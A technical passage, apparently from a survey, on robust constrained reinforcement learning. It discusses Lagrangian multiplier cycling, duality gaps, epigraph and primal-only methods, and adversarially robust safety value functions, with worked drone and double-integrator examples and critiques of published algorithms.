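
This is good evidence that anticipating the opponent stabilizes the game between agent and adversary. It provides little evidence about cost budgets, because the experiment's only constraint limits the adversary. The system also has only two state variables and a known solution, and Yu and colleagues left high-dimensional control to future work.

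### How the multiplier can cycle

Even if the agent and the adversary always respond perfectly, the updates to λ can still go wrong. In the two-route example, the drone has a cost budget of 2, and a sidewind makes route A unsafe. If λ starts at 1.5, route A is worth 9 − 4 × 1.5 = 3 in its worst wind, the sidewind, and route B is worth 4 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.25 in a headwind. The agent takes B at a cost of 0.5, and λ falls because the cost is under the budget.

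With a step size of 0.4, λ drops to 0.9. When λ is below 1, the Lagrangian adversary chooses a headwind on route A, so the agent switches to A and observes a cost of only 1. λ then falls to 0.5, 0.1 and finally 0. Training appears to have succeeded, but the agent ends up on the unsafe route.

With a smaller step of 0.1, λ stays above 1 but never converges. The agent prefers A when λ is below about 1.43 and B when it is above.

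| λ | Route | Wind | Observed cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | B | headwind | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| 1.35 | A | sidewind | 4 | 1.55 |
| 1.55 | B | headwind | 0.5 | 1.40 |
| 1.40 | A | sidewind | 4 | 1.60 |
| 1.60 | B | headwind | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| 1.45 | B | headwind | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 1.30 | A | sidewind | 4 | 1.50 |

The agent takes route A three times in seven, and the average observed cost equals the budget of 2. But the adversary never sends a sidewind on route B. In a lasting sidewind, A costs 4 and B costs 1, so the same mixture of routes averages 2.29, which is over budget. If the engineer deploys only the final policy, the drone's cost in a sidewind will be either 4 or 1, depending on when training stops.

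### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillation by treating λ as the output of a controller. The usual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as cost returns to the budget. The agent then keeps cutting cost well below the budget, λ falls for too long, and cost rises again.

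Their remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current violation J_c − d, I is the running sum of violations (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D weight the three terms, and setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the usual update.

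Suppose the budget is 10, the cost has just risen from 12 to 14, and I was 20 before this iteration. With K_I = 0.05, integral control alone gives λ = 0.05 × 24 = 1.2. Adding proportional and derivative terms with K_P = K_D = 0.1 gives λ = 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.8, so the multiplier responds much more quickly. If the cost then falls to 9, integral control still gives 1.15, while PID control drops to 1.05 and lets the agent return to earning reward. When λ is large, Stooke and colleagues also divide the agent's objective by 1 + λ to prevent an enormous policy update.

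They tested the method without an adversary in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. On a task with a four-legged robot that has 12 joints, the proportional term damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the derivative term removed the initial overshoot. Raising K_I to 0.1 also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. In all four tasks they examined closely, proportional control reduced total violations during training for values of K_I below 0.1.

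*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID control and the usual multiplier update, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the PID agent had a lower average safety cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). The evidence therefore supports PID control on some tasks but not as a general rule.

In the two-route example, PID control doesn't help, because damping works on behaviour that changes gradually and this agent switches its whole route at once. With K_P = K_I = 0.1 and no derivative term, λ eventually swings between 1.30 and 1.95, a wider range than before, and the agent still takes route A three times in seven.

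The cycle stops if the agent's choice of route changes gradually as λ changes. Adding an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness, to the Lagrangian has this effect, because the agent then chooses each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses such a bonus to study when the multiplier and the final policy, rather than their averages over training, converge in ordinary CMDPs. In the example, the usual update with a step of 0.1 now brings λ to rest near 1.51, where the agent takes route A 43 percent of the time. The cost in a lasting sidewind is still 2.29, however, because at that value of λ the adversary still sends a headwind on route B. A better update rule can therefore stop λ from moving without making the policy safe. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025)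 removes the multiplier, partly because the mathematics that justifies it can fail in robust problems.

### Mirror descent for robust constrained MDPs

The mirror descent method of Bossens and Nitanda is the most complete attempt to prove that the whole loop converges. The agent's update, when it keeps a separate probability for every state and action, is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

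where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward minus the weighted cost, less a penalty for departing from the old policy later in the episode. The constant τ controls how far the policy can move. If two actions start with equal probability and one has a value higher by 1, its probability rises to 73 percent with τ = 1 and to about 52 percent with τ = 10.

After several such updates, the adversary takes its own mirror steps to lower the agent's Lagrangian. The λ update then uses the cost measured in fresh episodes, run with the updated policy and transition model.

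The theory uses the augmented multiplier, with the current violation scaled by λ's step size. Apart from how it avoids negative values, this is PID control with K_P = K_I and no derivative term, although Bossens and Nitanda derived it differently.

The proofs rest on four assumptions:

- Rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1.
- Every state has some chance of being the starting state.
- For every transition model in the uncertainty set, some policy meets the constraints with room to spare.
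- The uncertainty set is convex and rectangular.

If the algorithm has exact values and gradients, the gap between its worst-case Lagrangian and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T iterations. An entropy bonus makes convergence exponential, but the algorithm then converges to the solution of the altered problem that includes the bonus. When the algorithm has to estimate values from T samples, the average error shrinks as T^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many samples. The abstract of the published version of Bossens and Nitanda's paper gives only this last rate.

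The sample-based result bounds only the average cost over all the policies produced in training, with each policy measured against the adversary at that point. The seven-step cycle in the two-route example meets such a bound exactly but still exceeds the budget in a sidewind. The theorem also assumes that the adversary's updates use exact gradients.

The permitted disturbance is very small, too. Up to a constant factor, the L1 radius of the uncertainty set must be

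(1 − γ)⁴ / (2γ² m ln A)

for m constraints and A actions. With one constraint, two actions and γ = 0.9, this expression is about 0.00009. With γ = 0.99 it is about 0.000000007. The radii in Bossens's grid experiments, at 0.03 and above, were millions of times larger than the second figure, so the theorem is a long way from covering the disturbances that a robot meets.

Bossens and Nitanda's practical version replaces the table of probabilities with neural networks. When the adversary moves more than half the maximum permitted distance from the nominal model, the algorithm relaxes the penalty on policy changes so that the agent can adapt. The experiments compare this algorithm with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. The table gives penalized returns after short training runs of 20,000 steps on cartpole and 16,000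 on inventory management with one kind of stock. All six agents have a cost constraint.

| Method | Cartpole, average | Cartpole, lowest | Inventory, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no adversary | −23.6 | −229.3 | −1,597 |
| PPO with adversary | −39.4 | −387.5 | −1,660 |
| Mirror descent, no adversary | 35.5 | 8.6 | −942 |
| Mirror descent with adversary | 34.3 | 25.3 | −1,083 |
| Augmented mirror descent, no adversary | 35.0 | 13.8 | −1,369 |
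| Augmented mirror descent with adversary | 33.8 | 24.0 | −838 |

On cartpole, training with an adversary lowered the mirror descent agent's average score by about one point but raised its lowest score from 8.6 to 25.3. The same kind of adversary lowered both the average and lowest scores for PPO. In the inventory task, the augmented method with an adversary reached −838 after 16,000 steps. The best of the other constrained methods took 400,000 steps to match that score.

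More training did not always make the agents more robust. After 200,000 steps on cartpole, the lowest score of the plain mirror descent agent with an adversary had dropped from 25.3 to 12.3. A simpler mirror descent method that estimates values from complete episodes had a lowest score of about 22 after the same number of steps, with or without an adversary. The advantage of the main method is therefore mostly speed. All the altered environments lay inside the uncertainty set used for training, so these scores don't measure robustness outside it.

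### Local minima and claims of global convergence

Proofs that robust training finds the best policy often rely on subgradient dominance, which means that if no small change to a policy improves its worst case, no large change does either. Ordinary MDPs have an equivalent property if every state can be a starting state. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2025) presented its algorithm as the first guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for an RCMDP, and the guarantee depended on subgradient dominance.

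A year later, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that the property can fail. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two transition models. The agent minimizes a cost, which it incurs in state s₊. Under the first model, action 1 always leads from s₁ or s₂ to s₁. Action 2 leads from s₁ to s₊, but an agent that takes it in s₂ stays there. The second model swaps the roles of s₁ and s₂.

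Always choosing action 1 has a worst-case cost of 0.1, which comes entirely from episodes that start in s₊. Always choosing action 2 has a higher worst-case cost, 0.505, but no small change to the policy lowers it. If the agent shifts 1 percent of its probability in s₁ to action 1, its cost under the first model falls by about 0.0004. Under the second model, where s₁ was safe, its cost rises by about 0.07. A shift in s₂ has the same effects with the models exchanged. An algorithm that starts from this policy and takes small steps to reduce the worst-case cost therefore stays close to it, although always choosing action 1 has about a fifth of the cost.

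The 2025 proof mistakenly treats the gradient of one worst-case model as interchangeable with the average gradient of several. When two models tie for worst, their gradients can point in opposite directions and average to zero, even though neither is zero.

Kitamura and colleagues also proved that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard for a finite set of transition models, even though evaluating a policy and its gradient is easy. For RCMDPs with several constraints, deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard, even with a rectangular set. With one constraint and a rectangular set, dynamic programming can find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, and comparing that cost with the budget shows whether any policy meets the constraint.

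Some guarantees still hold despite the counterexample, because dominance holds if each policy has a unique worst transition model, or if a single model gives the highest future cost for every state and action. The second condition covers sets in which the adversary chooses the transitions for each state and action independently. At a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is an ordinary reward, so dominance also holds for these sets in Bossens and Nitanda's setting. Their rates also cover sets in which the choices for different actions in the same state are linked. Kitamura and colleagues regard dominance for those sets as an open question, although they expect it to hold.

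The uncertainty sets that matter in robotics often don't meet these conditions. Changing a robot's mass or limb length does not give a rectangular set. Mankowitz and colleagues trained their agents on the worst of three altered simulators, which form a finite set of the kind in the hardness result. With such a set, an agent may stop improving while still far from the best policy. Repeating the training from different starting points can reveal this problem but can't rule it out.

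## When does the Lagrangian method give the wrong policy?

Cycling and local minima can stop an algorithm from solving the Lagrangian problem. Even an algorithm that solves it exactly may return the wrong policy, because the Lagrangian and constrained problems can have different solutions.

For a robust problem, let J_r(π) be the lowest return of a policy under any permitted disturbance, and J_c(π) its highest cost. The constrained problem is then equivalent to

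max_π min_{λ ≥ 0} [ J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) ]

Here λ moves last. If a policy exceeds the budget, a growing λ drives its value towards minus infinity, so the agent never picks it. If the policy stays within the budget, the minimum is its reward, at λ = 0. Lagrangian algorithms swap the order:

min_{λ ≥ 0} max_π [ J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) ]

The value of this dual problem is never below that of the original, and the difference is called the duality gap. Strong duality means that the gap is zero. It holds for an ordinary CMDP if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, which is known as Slater's condition.

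### One adversary for two worst cases

A Lagrangian adversary picks a single disturbance, so it does not compute J_r and J_c separately. This changes the answer in the two-route example.

Suppose the drone takes route A with probability p. Its reward is lowest in a headwind, at 4 + 2p, and its cost is highest in a sidewind, at 1 + 3p. The budget of 2 limits p to at most 1/3, so the drone can guarantee a reward of at most 4.67. The table shows what the dual problem gives instead. All values include the budget term 2λ.

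| λ | Route A, one adversary | Route B, one adversary | Better route, one adversary | Better route, separate adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.67 | 6.67 | 5 | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 1.43 | 6.14 | 6.14 | 6.14 | 5.43 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

With one adversary, the lowest value is 6, at λ = 0, where the drone always takes route A, which has a cost of 4 in a sidewind. The earlier cycle stayed around a second low point near λ = 1.43, where the drone took A three times in seven. An optimizer that found the true minimum would therefore produce a less safe policy than the cycle did.

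The fix is to train one adversary to minimize reward and another to maximize cost, and to measure reward against the first and cost against the second. The lowest value is then 4.67, at λ = 2/3, which matches the true optimum. This works for any problem with a single decision, because the worst reward is a concave function of the mixing probabilities and the worst cost is a convex one, so strong duality follows from Slater's condition. The fix requires episodes against both adversaries, and it gives the right λ but not the policy. Both routes have the same value at λ = 2/3, so the algorithm still has to work out how often to take each, for example by averaging over training.

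### The gap in sequential problems

When the agent makes many decisions in a row, separate adversaries may not be enough. The usual proof of strong duality relies on the visitation distribution, which gives the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. In an ordinary CMDP, return and cost are linear in this distribution. The set of possible distributions is also convex, because any weighted average of two policies' distributions is itself the distribution of some policy. The problem is therefore a linear program.

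In a robust problem, each policy has its own worst-case transition model. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives an example in which the visitation distributions under these models do not form a convex set, so the usual proof of strong duality no longer works. The paper does not show a duality gap, although Ganguly and colleagues (2026) cite the result as showing that strong duality generally fails.

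Wang and colleagues solved the dual problem anyway. They objected that the methods of Russel and Mankowitz evaluate a policy under its worst model but then improve it as if that model did not depend on the policy. Their algorithm follows the gradient of the worst-case values and reaches a stationary point, to within a tolerance ε, in a number of steps proportional to ε⁻⁴, though that point may not be the best policy even for the dual problem. If λ ends below its upper limit, the policy violates the constraint by at most 2ε. In tests on random problems, a frozen-lake grid and a taxi task, the method met the worst-case constraint and earned more reward than a version of the earlier approach, which also met it.

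*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit example of a duality gap. The example has two states, which can be pictured as a machine at work and a machine under inspection. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the machine is at work, and the constraint requires a discounted total of at least ρ steps under inspection. While the machine is at work, the agent can let it continue or request an inspection, and a request succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of inspection, the machine returns to work. The reward is lowest when requests succeed often, while the constraint is hardest to meet when they succeed rarely.

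The paper sets γ = 0.5 and ρ = 1 and reports a gap of 21/22, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 of a step under inspection, so the problem has no solution at ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.1, the problem has a solution. The best policy requests an inspection with probability 0.42 at each step spent at work and guarantees a reward of 1.727. The dual value is 1.755, which leaves a small gap of about 0.028.

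Although the gap is small, no value of λ selects the right policy. The policy that maximizes the Lagrangian either never requests an inspection, which breaks the constraint, or always requests one, which guarantees a reward of only 1.455, about 16 percent below the optimum.

### When strong duality returns

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, closed the duality gap by having the agent draw one deterministic policy at the start of each episode and follow it until the end. The agent's worst-case reward and cost are then averages over the policies it may draw, so both are linear in the probabilities of drawing each policy. Strong duality therefore holds under Slater's condition.

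In the inspection example, the agent would draw "always request" with probability 0.45 and "never request" otherwise. This meets the constraint on average and guarantees 1.755, which equals the dual value and is slightly more than any policy that randomizes at each step can guarantee. But in 55 percent of episodes the machine gets no inspection. A designer who cares about each episode would not accept this, even though the expected total is the same.

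Zhang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current λ and updating λ, then returns one of the policies it found, drawn at random. Finding the best policy for a fixed λ is the difficult part. They have an efficient method with a proof for one kind of uncertainty set, in which the next state is arbitrary with a small fixed probability and otherwise follows the nominal model. For general sets, they prove that the usual approach of choosing the best-looking action in each state cannot work.

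### The epigraph form

Kitamura et al. (2025) showed that a gradient method applied to the Lagrangian can stop at a poor policy even when λ is correct. In their example, the objective is worst under one transition model and the constraint under another. At a certain poor policy, any change that improves the objective worsens the constraint by the same amount, so the two gradients cancel and the algorithm stops. A slight change to the example makes this policy a strict local minimum, whose Lagrangian exceeds the lowest possible value by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9, that is about 1.7, when the largest possible total cost is 10.

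Their remedy, the epigraph form, drops the multiplier and searches for the highest reward target y that a safe policy can guarantee. For each target, an inner loop looks for the policy that minimizes the larger of two shortfalls:

max{ y − J_r(π), J_c(π) − d }

At each step, the inner loop follows only the gradient of the larger term, so it never adds two opposing gradients. If the result is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within the budget, and the outer loop raises y. Otherwise, it lowers y. Each round halves the range of possible answers.

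For the drone, suppose the search starts with a range of 4 to 6. At y = 5, the best mixture takes route A 40 percent of the time and misses both requirements by 0.2, so the target is too high. At y = 4.5, the best mixture takes A 30 percent of the time and meets both with 0.1 to spare. The next two targets are 4.75, which fails by 0.05, and 4.625, which succeeds by 0.025. The search approaches 4.67. As the margins shrink, small errors matter more, and misjudging a policy's cost by 0.03 can make the algorithm discard the half of the range that contains the answer.

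The paper tested the method on randomly generated environments with five constraints, averaging results over ten random seeds. The method quickly found a policy that met all the constraints at a low objective cost. The Lagrangian method failed to do so with a rectangular uncertainty set, and a version of it that averaged its policies failed with a set of five models.

The original guarantee was a near-optimal policy after about ε⁻⁴ evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. It relied on subgradient dominance, and the paper now opens with an erratum withdrawing it. The outer search is still valid if another method solves the inner problem. Restricting the problem to one constraint does not obviously restore the guarantee. The inner loop usually settles where the two shortfalls are equal, and there one model can be worst for the reward and another for the cost. That would violate the unique-worst-model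 condition in the 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues.

### Avoiding the binary search

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, replaced the nested loops with one. Their algorithm, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), treats the objective as a cost J_0 that is never negative, and minimizes

max{ J_0(π)/λ, J_c(π) − d }

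for a large fixed λ. When the policy is well over budget, the second term is larger and the agent works on the constraint. When it is within budget, the first term is larger and the agent works on the objective. Each update also limits how far the policy moves.

This formula always leaves a small violation when the budget limits the reward. If the drone's objective is 9 minus its reward and λ = 30, the two terms balance when it takes route A 38 percent of the time, and its worst cost is then 2.14. The paper proves that setting λ to 2/((1 − γ)ε) keeps the violation below ε.

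To remove the violation entirely, RNPG targets a budget that is lower by a margin ξ. It is then guaranteed to find a policy that meets the constraint and is within ε of optimal after a number of iterations proportional to 1/(ξ²ε²). This guarantee assumes that the optimal policy itself stays at least ξ under budget. The drone's optimal policy has a worst cost of exactly 2, so it has no such margin, and the same is true whenever using more of the budget would increase the reward. Without a known ξ, the guarantee weakens to a violation of up to ε after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴.

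Even RNPG's guarantee appears to conflict with the 2026 paper's NP-hardness result, because the guarantee covers several constraints with rectangular uncertainty sets. If P ≠ NP, the two results can both be right only if RNPG's assumptions exclude the hard cases. Ghosh co-wrote both papers.

In practice, the single loop saves time. On four small problems, RNPG took 49 to 177 seconds, while the epigraph method took 191 to 620, depending on the problem and the discount factor. RNPG was about two to six times as fast. It was also the only method to satisfy the constraint in a CartPole test with neural networks, where evaluations are noisy and the binary search is unreliable.

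### Rectified robust policy optimization

Ma and colleagues' answer to the duality gap, rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO), also improves one quantity at a time. It keeps a reward target and checks the policy's worst-case values in each round:

1. If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, improve that constraint.
2. If it meets the constraints but its reward falls short of the target by more than δ, improve the reward.
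3. If it meets everything, save it and set the target to its reward.

The algorithm saves its best safe policy, so it can return that one instead of the policy it holds when training stops. However, an implementation needs some way to raise the target, because the published pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged in step 3 and the next round would save the same policy again.

After T rounds, RRPO's reward is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the optimum, where c measures how far apart the transition models in the uncertainty set can be. Training shrinks the first term but not the second. The tolerance δ contains the same two terms, so the permitted violation also grows with the size of the disturbances. An earlier version of the proof left out the O(c) term, which the authors added after public review revealed an error. They acknowledge that an algorithm trained only on the nominal model should have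 a bound of the same form, so the theorem gives no reason to expect RRPO to be safer than ordinary constrained training.

The experiments are more encouraging. On a 4-by-6 grid, RRPO learned a longer route that stayed safe when moves could slip, while the non-robust method took the shortest route. In the Mountain Car task, where a weak car has to climb a hill, the constraint penalized speeds above 0.06. When gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO had a much lower constraint cost than the non-robust method. On a simulated cheetah with an energy limit, RRPO got more reward than a robust primal-dual method while staying within the same limit.

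### RHC-UCRL

All of these methods describe the disturbance as a set of transition models around a known or sampled nominal model. Robust Hallucinated Constrained Upper-Confidence RL (RHC-UCRL), which Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh published in April 2026, instead gives the adversary its own actions and learns how they affect the world. The next state is

s_{h+1} = f(s_h, a_h, ā_h) + ω_h

where a is the agent's action, ā is the adversary's, ω is random noise and f is unknown. After each episode, the algorithm fits a model to all the data so far. The model predicts a mean next state μ and an uncertainty Σ, which shrinks as data accumulate. Any function within β times Σ of the mean counts as plausible.

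"Hallucination" means letting an extra policy η, with values between −1 and 1, choose among the plausible functions:

f̃ = μ + β η Σ

An optimistic estimate picks η to make the outcome as good as possible, and a pessimistic estimate picks it to make the outcome as bad as possible. Each episode then runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over adversaries, using optimistic estimates.
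2. The adversary chooses its most harmful reply to that policy, using pessimistic estimates.
3. The two play an episode in the real environment, and the algorithm refits the model.

Optimism makes the agent try policies that might turn out well, and the resulting data confirm or correct the estimate. Pessimism also leads to trying attacks that might do damage, so the data test those estimates too.

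The objective uses a rectified penalty in place of a multiplier that adapts. In terms of cost, it is

max_π min_ν { J_r(π, ν) − λ [J_c(π, ν) − d]₊ }

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and λ is fixed at a high value. The Lagrangian rewards the agent for staying under budget, but this penalty does not. Ganguly and colleagues say that the penalty separates the attack on the reward from the attack on the constraint. The formula does not do so, because one adversary still chooses a single ν for both terms.

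In the drone example with λ = 30, the adversary can send a headwind, which leaves a reward of 4 + 2p and no penalty, or a sidewind, which leaves 5 + 4p − 30(3p − 1) once the cost exceeds the limit of 2. The agent does best where these are equal, at p ≈ 0.352. Its guaranteed value is then 4.70, but a sidewind gives a cost of about 2.06. For general λ, the cost exceeds the limit by 5/(3λ − 2), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. With separate adversaries, any λ above 2/3 would give exactly p = 1/3. RHC-UCRL's policies are deterministic, so it would take route B here, but an agent that can steer anywhere between two routes faces the same trade-off.

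The paper bounds two totals over T episodes. The regret R_T adds up how much less worst-case return the agent earned than the best policy would have. The violation V_T adds up how far each episode missed the constraint, and safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones. Apart from constants, both bounds have the form

β_T^H · C^H · H^1.5 · √(T Γ_T)

where H is the episode length and Γ_T measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. For suitable models, the average regret and violation per episode go to zero as T grows. The regret bound also depends on λ, which the theorem increases with the number of episodes.

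The factor C^H arises because a small error in the predicted state can grow at every later step. The constant C is at least 1 + L_f, where L_f limits how much f can stretch the distance between two states. If L_f = 1 and the other contributions to C are zero, then C = 2. For an episode of 500 steps, C^H is then about 10^150, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a task of that length.

Another weakness of the violation bound is that it measures cost against the adversary that actually played. If that adversary responds to the drone's mixture with a headwind, the measured violation is zero, even though a sidewind would put the drone over budget.

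Ganguly and colleagues describe their work as the first on safety-constrained reinforcement learning with an explicit adversary. That claim is too broad, because in 2023 *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* had already trained an agent in a constrained zero-sum game, and Bossens had published Adversarial RCPG. Their narrower claim to have the first bounds on both regret and constraint violation in this setting may still be correct.

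The tests use neural networks instead of exact optimization, so the bounds do not strictly apply. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state, and their disagreement serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The only baseline is RH-UCRL, the earlier algorithm without a constraint.

On CartPole, the adversary disturbs the velocity of the cart and the rotation of the pole, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 30 on the total. With λ = 30, RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed under the limit. RH-UCRL got slightly less reward and was persistently over the limit after about 1,000 episodes. On Pendulum, the adversary disturbs the angle and the angular velocity, and each step with the pendulum below a height of 0.7 adds 1 to the cost. With λ = 50, RHC-UCRL kept its cost within the limit, while RH-UCRL got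 more reward but was unsafe throughout.

A baseline that ignores cost would likely exceed a cost limit with or without an adversary. These results show that the penalty works on two small tasks. The experiments would also need a constrained agent trained without an adversary, and another trained with an ordinary multiplier, to show whether the adversary or the rectified form helps.

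## What if the constraint must hold at every step?

A cost budget limits only the average cost across episodes, so an agent can meet it and still fail disastrously in a few of them. Discounting weakens the limit further. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at time 500 adds less than 0.007 to the cost, so an agent that crashes at that point in every episode is still within budget.

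A stepwise constraint, h(x) ≥ 0, excludes both kinds of behaviour. Algorithms that enforce it have to track the worst moment of an episode instead of a sum of costs, which requires a different value function.

### The safety value

The safety value of a state is the lowest h that will occur from there on if the agent acts as safely as it can and the adversary does as much harm as it can:

V_h(x) = max_π min_ν min_t h(x_t), starting from x_0 = x

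If V_h(x) is 0.3, the agent can keep a margin of 0.3 forever. If it is −0.2, then for every policy, some permitted disturbance leads to a violation of at least 0.2.

The definition comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that treats safety as a game between a controller and a disturbance. Engineers can compute the value on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) puts the practical limit at about five state variables, far fewer than it takes to describe a walking robot. Reinforcement learning can approximate the value in larger problems.

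Write f(x, a, ā) for the next state when the agent takes action a and the adversary takes action ā. The lowest margin in an episode is either the present one or the lowest of the later ones, so

V_h(x) = min{ h(x), max_a min_ā V_h(f(x, a, ā)) }

The adversary chooses ā after seeing a, which gives it an advantage at every step.

This recursion can have too many solutions. For a robot that stays where it is forever with h = 1, it reduces to V_h = min{1, V_h}, which every number up to 1 satisfies. Adding a discount factor γ_h between 0 and 1 removes the ambiguity:

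V_h(x) = (1 − γ_h) h(x) + γ_h min{ h(x), max_a min_ā V_h(f(x, a, ā)) }

For the stationary robot, the only solution is now 1. In general, applying the right-hand side to any two candidate value functions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ_h times its previous size. The right-hand side is therefore a contraction, and applying it repeatedly leads to the same solution from any starting guess. As γ_h approaches 1, that solution approaches the true safety value.

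For any smaller γ_h, the discounted value overestimates safety. Suppose h stays at 1 for n steps, then drops to −0.5 and stays there. The true safety value is −0.5, but the discounted value is 1 − 1.5γ_h^n. With γ_h = 0.99, this is negative only if the drop is at most 40 steps away, and with γ_h = 0.85 only if it is at most two steps away. An algorithm with a low γ_h therefore learns quickly about imminent danger but classifies some states as safe even though a later violation is unavoidable. Rao and colleagues start at 0.85 and raise the factor to 0.99 during training.

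### A state that is already lost

The states with V_h(x) ≥ 0 form the largest robust invariant set. A state outside the set may satisfy h(x) ≥ 0 now, but a permitted disturbance can make a violation unavoidable.

*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a double integrator, an object that moves along a line. The agent can change the object's velocity at a rate of up to 1, and the disturbance can change it at a rate of up to 0.5. The object's position and velocity must both stay between −2 and 2.

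Suppose the object is at position 1 and moving towards the limit at speed 1.2. Both numbers are within their limits, and the object has a distance of 1 left. The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

- Without a push, the agent can decelerate at 1 and needs 1.2² / (2 × 1) = 0.72.
- If the disturbance pushes towards the limit, the net deceleration is only 0.5 and the agent needs 1.2² / (2 × 0.5) = 1.44.

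In the second case the object passes the limit at a speed of about 0.66 and stops at position 2.44. The state's safety value is about 0.28 without disturbances and −0.44 with them. No policy can keep the object within the limit in this case, because the agent is already braking as hard as it can. The object needed to arrive at position 1 with a speed of at most about 1.

The braking formula also gives the size of each set. Without disturbances, the agent can stay safe when starting from about 83 percent of the allowed combinations of position and speed, compared with 67 percent with disturbances. If the disturbance were as strong as the control, the adversary could cancel all braking, and no moving object would be safe.

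The double integrator is a good test of a learning algorithm because its true safe sets are known. Li and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the safety value with and without disturbances, and the boundaries of the learned sets closely matched the true ones.

### SAC-RIS

Li and colleagues' method for finding the set alternates between computing the safety value of the current policy under its worst disturbance and changing the policy so that, in each state, it takes the action with the highest safety value after the adversary responds. For a finite number of states, they proved that no state's safety value falls between rounds, so the invariant set never shrinks, and that the values converge to the true ones.

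The resulting policy always stays as far from danger as possible, which is rarely useful. A car that follows it would stay in the middle of the road and never head for its destination. But staying safe forever only requires actions that keep the state inside the invariant set. Let Q_h(x, a, ā) be the safety value when the agent takes action a and the adversary takes ā. The agent may choose any action for which Q_h is at least zero under the worst ā, and it can seek reward among those actions.

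SAC-RIS puts this idea into practice with neural networks. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions. A safety policy and an adversary train against each other on Q_h, while a separate task policy learns to maximize

E_x[ Q_r(x, a, ā) + λ Q_h(x, a, ā) ]

where Q_r is the expected future reward. The multiplier λ rises when the average of Q_h is negative and falls when it is positive.

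That average partly undoes the purpose of the method, because the theory requires a condition to hold at every state and the algorithm enforces it only on average. Suppose a batch has ten states, and the chosen action has a safety value of 0.1 in nine of them and −0.5 in the tenth. The average is 0.04, so λ falls, although the agent is about to lose control in the tenth state.

SAC-RIS nevertheless did well in two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent moves a cart to a target while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians of upright. In the second, a quadrotor follows a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5. The adversary pushes the cart or alters the motor thrusts, with up to half the agent's strength. The comparison methods were SAC with an ordinary cost multiplier and reachable actor-critic (RAC), which learns a safety value without an adversary. Against the adversary that SAC-RIS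 had learned, the SAC-RIS agents never violated the constraints, while the other agents did so many times. Without disturbances, all three methods earned similar rewards.

### DRAC

SAC-RIS has a single adversary, which attacks only safety, so the agent never learns to defend its reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li and colleagues added the missing opponent. Their algorithm, dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), trains five networks besides its critics:

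- The safety policy raises Q_h, and the safety adversary lowers it.
- The performance adversary lowers Q_r.
- The task policy raises Q_r(x, a, ā_r) + λ(x) Q_h(x, a, ā_h), where ā_r comes from the performance adversary and ā_h from the safety adversary.
- The multiplier network outputs a separate λ(x) for each state.

Reward and safety therefore each face their own worst case, which was the repair that the drone in a headwind or sidewind needed. The multiplier network also fixes the problem with averages, because safe states can no longer make up for a dangerous one. Where the safety policy cannot keep Q_h above zero, a further training signal pulls λ(x) towards its maximum. The task policy then largely ignores reward and tries to limit the violation. (In the published pseudocode, the multiplier network moves up its loss function. It has to move down, or λ(x) would rise in safe states.)

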